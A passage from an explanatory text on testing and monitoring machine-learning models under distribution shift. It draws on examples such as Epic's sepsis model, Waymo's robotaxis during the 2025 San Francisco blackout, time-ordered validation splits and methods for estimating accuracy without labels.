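| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, so this time the developer's figures held up in other hospitals and on later patients. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same hospital stays. The new version's scores fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

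The model succeeded after all four health systems had tuned it on their past patients, so the study cannot show how it would have performed without that tuning. The thresholds suggest that tuning did not make scores comparable between hospitals, since a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or receive far too many alerts.

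The model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. The AUCs in the table treat each hospital stay as one case. When the researchers scored every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and sepsis followed within that time for only 2–4% of the predictions above the alert threshold.

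### When predictions change the outcome

By the time of this study, doctors were already responding to the model's alerts, and their responses can distort its measured accuracy in either direction. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, and 20 of them would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. If the alerts lead to early treatment that prevents 10 of those cases, the records will show only 10 correct alerts, and the model's measured precision will be 10% instead of 20%.

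Alerts can also make a model look more precise because of how researchers identify sepsis. The definition in the 2026 study requires failing organs and a suspected infection, and it infers the suspicion from the doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics. If alerts prompt such orders for 20 patients whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show 40 correct alerts instead of 20, doubling the model's apparent precision without helping any patient.

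Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated their results. A large distortion is unlikely, because they found that the recorded rate of sepsis hardly changed when the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. But a stable rate does not rule out a large distortion, because extra recorded cases can offset prevented ones.

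In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem *performative prediction*. They let the distribution of cases depend on the model in use:

$$\text{error in use}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, *z* a case, ℓ the model's error on that case, and *D*(θ) the distribution of cases that results when people act on the model's predictions. Held-out data come from a period when the previous model, or no model, was in use, so releasing the new model can itself shift the distribution of cases.

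Retraining on the new data is the natural remedy, but the new predictions change people's behaviour again. Suppose a road takes 60 − 0.5θ minutes when an app predicts θ minutes, because a longer prediction sends more drivers elsewhere. If the app predicts 30 minutes, the drive takes 45. If it then predicts 45, the drive takes 37.5, and if it next predicts 37.5, the drive takes 41.25. The predictions approach 40 minutes, which is correct once drivers have responded to it.

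If drivers respond three times as strongly, so that the road takes 100 − 1.5θ minutes, 40 is still the correct prediction, but retraining moves away from it. Starting from a prediction of 30 minutes, the successive driving times are 55, 17.5 and 73.75 minutes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for a broad class of smooth error measures, retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The final model has the lowest possible error on the data it produces, but a different model might have a lower error on the data produced by its own use.

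### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections or in the middle of them.

According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), Waymo's cars are designed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they can go. This procedure had worked in smaller outages. On the day of a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and so many asked for confirmation at once that the employees fell behind.

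A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 50 arrive, most cars wait briefly. If 72 arrive, the queue grows by 12 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits 12 minutes. Testing one car at one dark light would not reveal this, because the wait depends on how many other cars are also requesting help. The usual error estimates assume independence, and that assumption fails when many cars rely on the same staff.

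Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate driverless taxis. Lights began to fail around noon, but the company says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. The 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

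This supports the explanation that the backlog, rather than an inability to recognise dark lights, caused most of the trouble. But the evidence for it comes almost entirely from the company. The city's records show some problems earlier in the day. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at around 3 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls, mostly on hold. One stalled car contributed to a 40-minute delay for an ambulance.

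Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative acknowledged at a January hearing a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The company has since added an alarm for sudden increases in cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quoted a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator who wanted the government to require backup remote staff as well. By July 2026, San Francisco's mayor was supporting a bill in Congress on how driverless cars deal with emergency crews, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported.

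Driverless cars have since failed in other unusual conditions. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). That month California also barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered an active construction closure. According to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem.

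Nusca also reports the company's figure that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over all its driverless miles up to June. This is compatible with the failures, because blackouts, floods and construction closures are too rare to affect the average much, and blocking an ambulance does not count as a crash.

### What gets into the record

Even this well-documented case has no agreed count of failures. In its summary of a city hearing, the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure of 1,593 is for stops, and only 829 cars were in the area. Some of those stops were ordinary waits in traffic. The stops also cannot be combined with the 7,000 successful crossings to calculate a failure rate, because a car that waited three minutes for confirmation and then crossed could be counted in both.

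The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was much higher, because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. It also says the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, which raised emergency calls by about 40%, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars. Waymo has kept the locations and durations of the stops confidential. These counts exclude human drivers who blocked an intersection that evening, so they cannot show whether ordinary taxis would have caused less trouble.

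Publicity also distorts estimates of how often deployed models fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 deployed models fail, and that half of the failures but only 2% of the successes are described in published accounts. Readers will then find 25 failures and 19 successes, and may conclude that most models fail, although only 5% do. *Twitter* (2014), a reply by Lazer and colleagues to other researchers, makes a similar point about their own example, stressing that not all big-data projects share the problems of Google Flu Trends.

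Many failures also go unnoticed. The flu errors came to light because the CDC published an independent figure every week, and the taxis stalled on public streets where people could see them. Few models have such a check. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, so those hospitals can't report failures that the tests would have revealed.

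## Validation before release

If a hospital tests a sepsis model before use on records randomly held out of training, it learns how well the model does on more patients from the same wards and months. A more useful test holds out records that differ from the training data in the ways future patients will, such as records from a later year or another hospital.

### Splits that imitate use

A natural way to test a model that will predict the future is to use a *time-ordered split*, in which every test case is later than every training case. This shows how well a model built on the cut-off date would have predicted the following months. Replaying historical data repeats the test at many cut-off dates.

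Many popular datasets can't be used to test a model on data from a later period than its training data. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare models on tabular data. After excluding those with leaks or other faults, they found 53 that could contain changes over time, but only 15 with the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split.

Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight datasets of dated records, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and grocery delivery times. For four types of model, they compared three time-ordered splits with three random splits of the same sizes, training each model with 15 random seeds. The ranking of the models depended on the split. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, did better relative to the neural networks on random splits than on time-ordered ones in six of the eight datasets.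 A random split lets a model learn from cases just before and just after each test case, and the researchers suspect that XGBoost exploits this. XGBoost was still among the best models overall on the time-ordered splits, so the random splits mostly exaggerated a real advantage.

A single time-ordered split tests a model on only one period. If nothing unusual happened during that period, a good score is little evidence of how the model will perform under unusual conditions.

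A model meant for new hospitals should be tested on hospitals that were not in its training data. With records from five hospitals, the developer trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each hospital has been used for testing. Splitting the data by hospital can change the result a great deal, as it did for the tumour detectors in the WILDS benchmark. But five hospitals give only five tests, however many patients each has. Even if the model does well at all five, the calculation behind the rule of three shows that it could still fail at up to 45% of similar hospitals. The calculation also assumes that the five are a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model.

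A split by condition keeps a whole type of case out of training and tests the model on it, as Klemeš proposed for wet and dry years. The developer usually puts those cases back into the training data before release, so the score is too pessimistic for that condition. The score is more useful as a rough guide to performance under conditions that no record contains yet, and only if the model would have to extrapolate in a similar way.

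### Which data to tune on

Developers also set aside a *validation set*, which they use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues took theirs from the period just before the test period. Suppose a bank does the same with a year of purchases and tests its model on November and December. It trains the model on January to August and tunes it on September and October, so the model never trains on the two months closest to the test period.

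In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the same later test period and changed only how they divided the earlier data into training and validation sets. Dividing it at random instead of by time improved performance by 2.17% on average across 11 types of model. It also made the results less stable, raising the standard deviation of a model's scores by 154% on average, although XGBoost and a similar program account for nearly two-thirds of the total increase and the median rise was 75%.

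They trace the problem to two causes. The first is the time gap between the training data and the test data. When they moved the training data closer to the test period and kept the same validation data, three representative models improved by 1.62% on average. The second is that the validation set is closer in time to the training data than the test set is, so tuning favours models that do well over a short gap. Reducing this mismatch improved the results by 0.59%.

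Cai and Ye's split puts the validation set first, so the bank would tune on January and February and train on March to October. Across eight datasets, this split improved performance by 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%. Tuning on the past to predict the future can work if conditions drift at a steady rate, because purchases from two months before the training period are then about as unfamiliar to the model as purchases from two months after it. There is no reason to expect this after an abrupt break. Cai and Ye also developed the split on the same eight datasets, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

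The two papers agree that the final test should use later data, though they seem to disagree about splitting data by time. Cai and Ye's test cases are all later than their training and validation data, and they could detect the benefit of a random validation set only because they checked it on later data. The bank can therefore tune on whichever months work best, as long as it keeps the latest months for the final test and doesn't report the validation score as its expected error. Before release, it will probably retrain the model on the whole year, including November and December. The test score then describes how well the training procedure works, since nobody has tested the retrained model.

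### How much past data to count

The bank must also decide how many months of results to use when it estimates a model's current error. The trade-off between noise and outdated data is the same as for a training window. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, let the data decide. For each window of the latest *k* periods, they compute the model's average error $\hat\mu_k$ and a margin for sampling noise, $\hat\psi_k$. They then estimate the harm from old data by comparing the window with every shorter one:

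$$\hat\phi_k=\max_{i\le k}\big(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i|-\hat\psi_k-\hat\psi_i\big)_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A difference larger than the two margins combined is probably not noise, so the procedure attributes the excess to a change in conditions. It uses the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k+\hat\psi_k$.

Suppose the bank checks 1,000 purchases a month, and a model that used to misjudge 4% of them has misjudged 10% since a change three months ago. With margins of about 2.4 standard errors, as in Han and colleagues' experiments, four of the possible windows give these results:

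| Window | Measured error | Noise margin (points) | Estimated harm from old data (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0% | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| 3 months | 10.0% | 1.34 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 5 months | 7.6% | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| 12 months | 5.5% | 0.51 | 2.65 | 3.16 |

The procedure rejects the full year but picks five months instead of three, because the effect of the two outdated months is barely distinguishable from noise. It therefore estimates the error at 7.6%. Han and colleagues prove that as long as the margins hold, the estimate is off by at most three times what the best window would guarantee. That limit is 4.0 percentage points here, and the estimate is off by 2.4. The method prevents the worst mistakes from outdated results, but it can understate a recent deterioration.

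Comparing two models is often easier than estimating the error of either. In a month of unusually hard cases, both models make more mistakes, but the difference in their error may hardly change. Han and colleagues therefore apply the same procedure to this difference, and use a knockout tournament to choose among many models.

The tournament was tested against fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods on two tasks. One was to estimate the share of new machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, a share that changed slowly from week to week. The other was to predict apartment prices in Dubai, where conditions changed more abruptly from month to month.

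| Window for choosing a model | Deep learning papers: excess error (thousandths) | Dubai prices: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method avoided the large losses that came with a badly chosen window, though it was not the best on either task. A fixed window of 16 periods did just as well on both, but nobody could have known that in advance.

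Capponi and colleagues use the same pairwise comparison in their procedure for stock returns, but with a different tournament. In each round they pick one of the remaining models at random and compare it with all the others. The models that beat it go on to the next round, and if none does, it wins. Each pair has its own window. The expected number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of models. Their guarantee is slightly tighter than the knockout's, and it allows the distribution of inputs to change.

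In the stock-market replay, this procedure also beat cross-validation on the latest 36 months, which had an *R²* of 0.035. Adapting the window does not explain all of the difference, because always judging the models on their full record beat cross-validation too. The best window was not always short in a recession. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a longer record steadies the comparison when markets are volatile and may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one.

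Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exploit seasons or trends. Like the training windows discussed earlier, its window can't include last winter's data without also including data from the summer in between. The method also can't predict breaks.

### Stress tests

A *stress test* checks a particular behaviour that the average error can hide. In the simplest version, developers report results separately for each subgroup. They can also alter the inputs, for example by blurring photographs or deleting some of a patient's blood test results, and measure how much accuracy falls.

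Developers can test whether a model depends on one feature by using *matched pairs*, cases that differ only in that feature. A bank might submit 1,000 loan applications twice, changing only the applicant's postcode, and count how many decisions change. If the decision should not depend on postcode, the bank can treat each change as an error without knowing which applicants would have repaid. But some of the altered applications may be unrealistic, such as a cheap house in an expensive district, and the model's response to them may not matter.

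Running each stress test on several copies of the model trained with different seeds is worthwhile, because D'Amour and colleagues found that copies with nearly equal held-out scores can respond very differently to altered inputs. Rubachev and colleagues also found that scores generally varied more between seeds on time-ordered tests than on random ones. If results vary widely between copies, the training data probably do not determine the behaviour being tested, but similar results are less informative because all the copies may have the same fault.

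Subgroup results are least precise for the smallest groups, where models are also often least reliable. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel et al., 2023) proposes training a generative model on the real test data, using it to produce artificial members of a small group, and scoring the original model on them. The artificial cases contain no new information, but they let the estimate for a small group draw on patterns in the rest of the data. If income rises with education in every large group, the generator will tend to assume the same of a small one. When the small group is an exception, the artificial data may hide the problem the developer is looking for.

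In *Can You Rely on Your Model?*, van Breugel and colleagues estimated accuracy for groups defined by two features, such as young women, and compared the estimates with accuracy on a much larger set of real cases. With the real test data alone, the estimates were off by an average of 20.3 points. Using synthetic data reduced the average error to 11.9 points, which is still large. According to the appendix, they left out groups with fewer than 100 cases, so the result does not cover the rarest groups.

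The same generator can simulate a shift. In one experiment, van Breugel and colleagues trained it and several prediction models on American prostate cancer patients, then gave the generator the distribution of some features among British patients. The generator filled in the other features, and the researchers used these artificial patients to estimate how accurate the models would be in Britain. The estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 points when they used accuracy on American patients as the estimate and 18.0 when they resampled the American patients to match the British features.

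However, van Breugel and colleagues had balanced both datasets to contain equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which removed one real difference between the countries. Their method also assumes that everything else about a patient, including the outcome, keeps the same relation to the features that shift, so it cannot reveal a concept shift. They add that it can fail with only a handful of real cases.

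Developers who can still label more cases can also use *active testing*, which selects the cases to label so that a small number gives a good estimate of the error. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) analyses the benefits of synthetic data when the test set is small and fixed.

### The worst subgroup of a given size

Developers may not know which subgroups to check, but they can search for the worst one of a given size. Suppose a model reads three kinds of scan:

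| Kind of scan | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 2% |
| Emergency | 20% | 10% |
| Patient has a metal implant | 10% | 30% |

The overall error is 6.4%. The worst tenth of cases are the implant scans, with an error of 30%. Adding half the emergency scans gives the worst fifth, with an error of 20%, and the worst half has an error of 10.8%. These figures are also limits on the overall error after the mix of scans changes. For example, if no kind of scan becomes more than twice as common, and the error on each kind stays the same, the overall error can't exceed 10.8%.

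The hospital can also set the highest error it would accept, say 15%, and find the smallest shift that would reach it. The worst 34% of cases have an error of 15%, so the hospital's error will stay below the limit unless some kind of scan becomes about three times as common. At that point, 59% of the scans would be emergency ones, 30% would show implants and 11% would be routine.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this smallest shift the *stability* of a system. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes stability as easier to interpret than a worst-case error, because the developer does not have to guess the size of the shift in advance. But someone still has to judge whether a shift of that size is likely.

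The answer also depends on how the hospital measures the size of a shift. A common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which takes the logarithm of how many times more common each case has become and averages it over the new cases. By that measure, the smallest shift that brings the error to 15% raises the share of implant scans from 10% to 41% and leaves the share of emergency scans at 20%. A hospital that prepared only for many more emergencies would overlook this shift.

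With dozens of features, nobody can list every subgroup. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) use a second model to predict from a patient's features how large the first model's error will be. They select the patients with the highest predicted error and estimate the first model's error on them, correcting for the second model's own mistakes. The developer chooses which features' distributions may change and which must stay the same. The developer can then estimate, for example, how the first model would perform if doctors ordered a blood test more often for the same mix of patients.

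One evaluation of a sepsis model used data on 10,000 emergency patients at a hospital where doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, doctors ordered it for 23%. Among the 39% of patients at the first hospital on whom the model performed worst, the rate was also 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on this group roughly equalled its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

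The close match is encouraging, but it comes from only one comparison, between two hospitals with similar patients. The method predicts the worst case, so the match also means that the real shift happened to be about as harmful as a shift of that size could be. Accuracy is uninformative here too, because only 2.1% of the patients in the full dataset had sepsis. A model that never diagnosed it would have been right about 98% of the time.

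Error is hard to estimate in small subgroups. With the share of sepsis cases held fixed, the worst tenth of 10,000 patients contains only about 21 people with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that their method can underestimate the error in such groups because the second model smooths over rare cases. Namkoong and colleagues prove that estimating stability against a large loss of performance takes more data.

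Later work searches a wider range of shifts. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) allows subgroups defined by continuous features, such as age, and by combinations of features. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) looks for the smallest shift that raises error to a set limit, combining changes in how common cases are with changes to the inputs themselves. In its demonstration, a classifier gets two of 200 points (1%) wrong. Changing frequencies alone would raise the error to 30% only if those two points made up 30% of all cases. Slightly altering many points that the classifier gets right can also raise the error to 30%, and these alterations can represent problems such as a faulty sensor.

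### From old records to live use

Every method so far uses data the developer already has. *External validation* tests the finished model on data from elsewhere, preferably with an independent team in charge. It can expose a poor choice of outcome as well as a shift, as it did when researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's first sepsis model. But success at one outside hospital doesn't show that the model will work at others.

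In a *silent trial*, the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its predictions. The hospital learns how many alerts its nurses would receive and whether the model's inputs arrive in time. A blood result timestamped 9 a.m. in old records may not have reached the computer until noon. Because staff never see the alerts, the alerts cannot change the outcomes the hospital uses to check them.

The trial needs to last long enough to include about 100 sepsis cases to estimate the share that the model catches to within 10 percentage points. A hospital with two cases a day would need about seven weeks, or a full year to cover every season. Even then, the hospital would not know whether alerts lead doctors to treat patients sooner or whether nurses start to ignore them.

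The hospital can answer those questions with a *limited release*, which affects fewer people if something goes wrong. It might switch on the alerts in a few randomly chosen wards and compare their patients with those in the other wards.

A small release will usually not reveal rare failures. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 cases, a release covering 10,000 cases has about a 10% chance of including such a failure. Some problems appear only when many copies of a system are in use, such as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

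### Shifts that nobody has specified

Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in the emergency department. As with importance weighting, changing the frequencies of existing cases cannot add kinds of cases that the data lack. A developer can create such cases for a stress test, but only the ones they anticipate.

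Suppose a hospital had tested its sepsis model by splitting its records by date, searching them for the subgroup on which the model did worst, and running a silent trial in the first half of 2019. None of these tests would have included a COVID-19 patient. The hospital could also have reweighted its old records to simulate a winter with twice as many lung infections and no planned operations. That could have predicted part of the rise in alerts in spring 2020, but not how accurate the model would be for patients with a disease that no doctor had yet seen.

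## Estimating error once the model is in use

Tests before release can't cover every condition, so developers also need to check a model while it is in use. This is hard because inputs arrive immediately, but outcomes arrive late or never. A bank knows an applicant's income on the day of the application but may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays. It never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Until outcomes arrive, the bank can look for trouble only in the inputs and the model's outputs.

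### Detecting a change in the inputs

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. For a single number, such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the income at which the two sets differ most in the share of people who earn less. Suppose 30% of past applicants and 45% of this month's earn less than €25,000, a gap of 0.15, and the gap is smaller at every other income. With 1,000 people in each set, chance produces a gap above 0.06 only about 5% of the time, so the bank can conclude that its applicants have changed.

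A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, so comparing new images directly with old ones is a poor way to detect change. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several ways of condensing images before testing them. The best was to run the images through the model already in use and compare the probabilities it gave to each class. Across a range of artificial shifts, this method detected the change 47% of the time with 100 new images and 79% of the time with 10,000. Training a classifier to tell old images from new ones detected it 21% and 67% of the time.

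A detected shift can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a network on photographs of objects taken from one half of a circle, then gave it photographs taken from the other half. Their test for shift detected the change, but the network remained accurate. They even found a difference between the training and test digits of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Large samples make such findings more common. With a million inputs in each sample, a gap of 0.002 is enough to count as a shift.

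The size of the shift does not reliably indicate the harm either. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight prediction tasks on sales records. In three of them, 86% of the input features had changed significantly, and the average size of the change was the same. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points in one of these tasks but rose by 13.1 and 63.4 points in the other two. It rose in six of the eight tasks, which can happen when the most common outcomes become even more common.

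Harmful shifts can also go undetected. When only 10% of the images had changed, the best test in *Failing Loudly* detected the shift about half the time from 1,000 images. No test on inputs can detect a pure concept shift, since the inputs stay the same. This matters because *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and others that found that concept shift was the main cause of lost performance in a wide range of real examples.

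After detecting a shift, developers can label a few new cases to check whether the shift has made the model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. This quickly finds the cases the model is most likely to get wrong, but it can overstate the average error if most inputs haven't changed. A random sample avoids this bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, labelling 400 randomly chosen inputs gives the current error to within about 7 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

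### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for their chosen answer, called their *confidence*. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use it to estimate accuracy without labels. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out images. The developer finds the level that the model's confidence exceeds on exactly 900 of those images, say 70%. If its confidence exceeds 70% on 780 of 1,000 new images, the estimated accuracy is 78%. In their experiments on images and text, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

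Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every shift. Unlabelled data determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the correct answers. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have flu, 90% of those with flu cough, and 30% of the others do. A model that diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs is wrong 20% of the time. The share of patients who cough then rises from 60% to 78%. This could happen in two ways that leave the clinic's unlabelled records identical. If flu has become more common but its symptoms haven't changed, the model's error falls to 14%. If coughing patients have become more likely to visit the clinic but are as likely as ever to have flu, the error rises to 22%.

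Confidence is especially misleading when a model relies on a cue that has reversed. The accuracy of the best predictor for the simplified coloured digits falls from 90% to 10% when colour reverses, but its average confidence falls only from 90% to 81%. Garg and colleagues' threshold would give an accuracy estimate of about 77% if ties were broken at random.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

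Developers can also compare the answers of several models, which requires no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on held-out images and on new ones. When the networks' accuracies before and after a shift lie close to a straight line, as they do on many benchmarks, the pairs' agreement rates lie close to almost the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy after the shift.

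For photographs with artificial fog, on the probit scale, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% held-out accuracy, this gives

$$0.870\times 1.645-0.239=1.19,$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%. Where the pattern held, the method's estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

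If the agreement rates don't follow a clear line, a developer also knows not to trust the estimate. This happened on the tumour and wildlife images, where held-out accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy after the shift, with *R²* values for agreement of 0.23 and 0.42. But Baek and colleagues observed the matching lines without proving why they occur, and found them only for neural networks. Networks that all rely on the same misleading colour would keep agreeing after it reversed, so a good fit doesn't rule out a large error.

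### An upper limit instead of an estimate

An accuracy estimate that is right on average can still be dangerous if it is too high when the model is failing. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the confidence-based methods usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when true accuracy was lower.

Their own disagreement-based method, described earlier, instead gives an upper limit on the error. Suppose the model's held-out error is 5%, and the classifier trained to disagree with it on new data disagrees on 26% of new inputs and 1% of old ones. Under the method's assumption, the error on new data is at most 30% (the 5% held-out error plus the 25-point difference in disagreement), plus an allowance for sampling. With 5,000 inputs of each kind, the allowance is 4.8 points at 99% confidence.

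These are the results across their image datasets, leaving out networks trained to make old and new data look alike:

| Method | True error no higher than stated | Average miss when accuracy was overestimated | Average miss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% of cases | 11.9 points | 10.9 points |
| Confidence threshold | 29% | 8.2 points | 6.7 points |
| Disagreement limit | 99% | 0.1 points | 14.9 points |
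| Disagreement limit without sampling allowance | 76% | 7.7 points | 8.9 points |

The confidence threshold was too optimistic 71% of the time, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too optimistic about half the time. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried correcting the older methods by an amount learned from other datasets. The corrected methods came close to the intended reliability without reaching it, and their average error became larger than that of the disagreement limit.

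The limit is the better choice for deciding whether a model is safe to keep using when a wrong decision to continue would have serious consequences, although it will sometimes make a good model look bad. For tracking many low-risk models from week to week, the confidence threshold gives a closer estimate on average.

### Approving a batch of new data

Someone deciding whether to use a model may only need to know whether its accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical test of this for classifiers. The developer chooses the acceptable drop in accuracy, such as 5 percentage points, and trains a simple second model on separate held-out data. This model predicts whether the classifier is right on each case, using signals such as the classifier's confidence and the gap between its two most likely answers. The filter then averages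 these predictions over the old test data and over the new batch to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than the chosen amount.

The classifier is suitable if its accuracy on the new batch has not fallen by more than the margin, and unsuitable otherwise. The filter, however, returns only "suitable" or "inconclusive". It tests the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, and returns "suitable" only if the data make that unlikely. When it returns "inconclusive", the classifier may be unsuitable, or the batch may be too small to show that it is suitable.

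Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on the test data and 88% on the new batch, and the lowest acceptable accuracy is 85%. If 100 new cases give a standard error of 2 points, the estimate for the new batch is 1.5 standard errors above the limit. Approval at 95% confidence requires 1.64, so the verdict is "inconclusive". With 400 cases, the standard error falls to 1 point and the filter approves the model. Unlike the filter, a test for input shift gives a favorable result when the sample is too small, because it reports no shift if it can't detect one.

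Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a margin of zero. The filter never approved the model in the 8,400 cases where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, but wrongly approved it in some cases where the fall was smaller. When accuracy had risen by more than 3 points, it approved the model at least 80% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests, because the experiments reuse 46 batches of images and three trained networks.

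The guarantee against wrong approvals requires the second model's estimates to be equally accurate on old and new data. If they overstate accuracy by 5 points on the old data and 12 on the new, the developer has to reduce the margin by 7 points. The developer needs a small set of labelled new cases to find those figures. Pouget and colleagues also say the filter covers only covariate shift and average accuracy, so it is not meant for uses where a single mistake could be disastrous.

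The filter can still detect a problem when its estimate is badly wrong. If it used the coloured-digit model's average confidence, it would estimate a fall in accuracy from 90% to 81%, when the true accuracy was 10%. With a margin of 5 points, that drop would be enough to withhold approval.

### Certifying a model or declining to

Testable learning, described earlier, gives a guarantee instead of an estimate, but it may not return a model. Klivans and colleagues use two main techniques to decide whether to return one.

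One procedure checks how many new inputs have labels that the training data don't determine. Suppose a straight line through the centre of the data separates two classes, and the training data fix its angle to within 1 degree either way. All the possible lines then classify points identically except in two thin wedges, which together cover 4 of the 360 degrees. If only 1% of the new inputs fall in the wedges, a model based on any of these lines has an error of at most 1%. If 30% do, the procedure does not certify the model, even though the model might classify all of them correctly.

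The other technique checks whether the input features, and products of those features, have similar averages in the old and new data. If all the averages are close enough, a polynomial fitted to the old data will also work on the new. The number of averages grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million for 100 features and products of up to four of them. For some types of rule, Klivans and colleagues prove that any procedure of this kind takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, even though ordinary learning is faster.

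As before, the certificate requires a simple rule that holds for both old and new cases, so it doesn't protect against concept shift. The training inputs must also follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, or pass a test for it. These conditions rule out most current uses in hospitals and banks.

### Intervals that adjust as outcomes arrive

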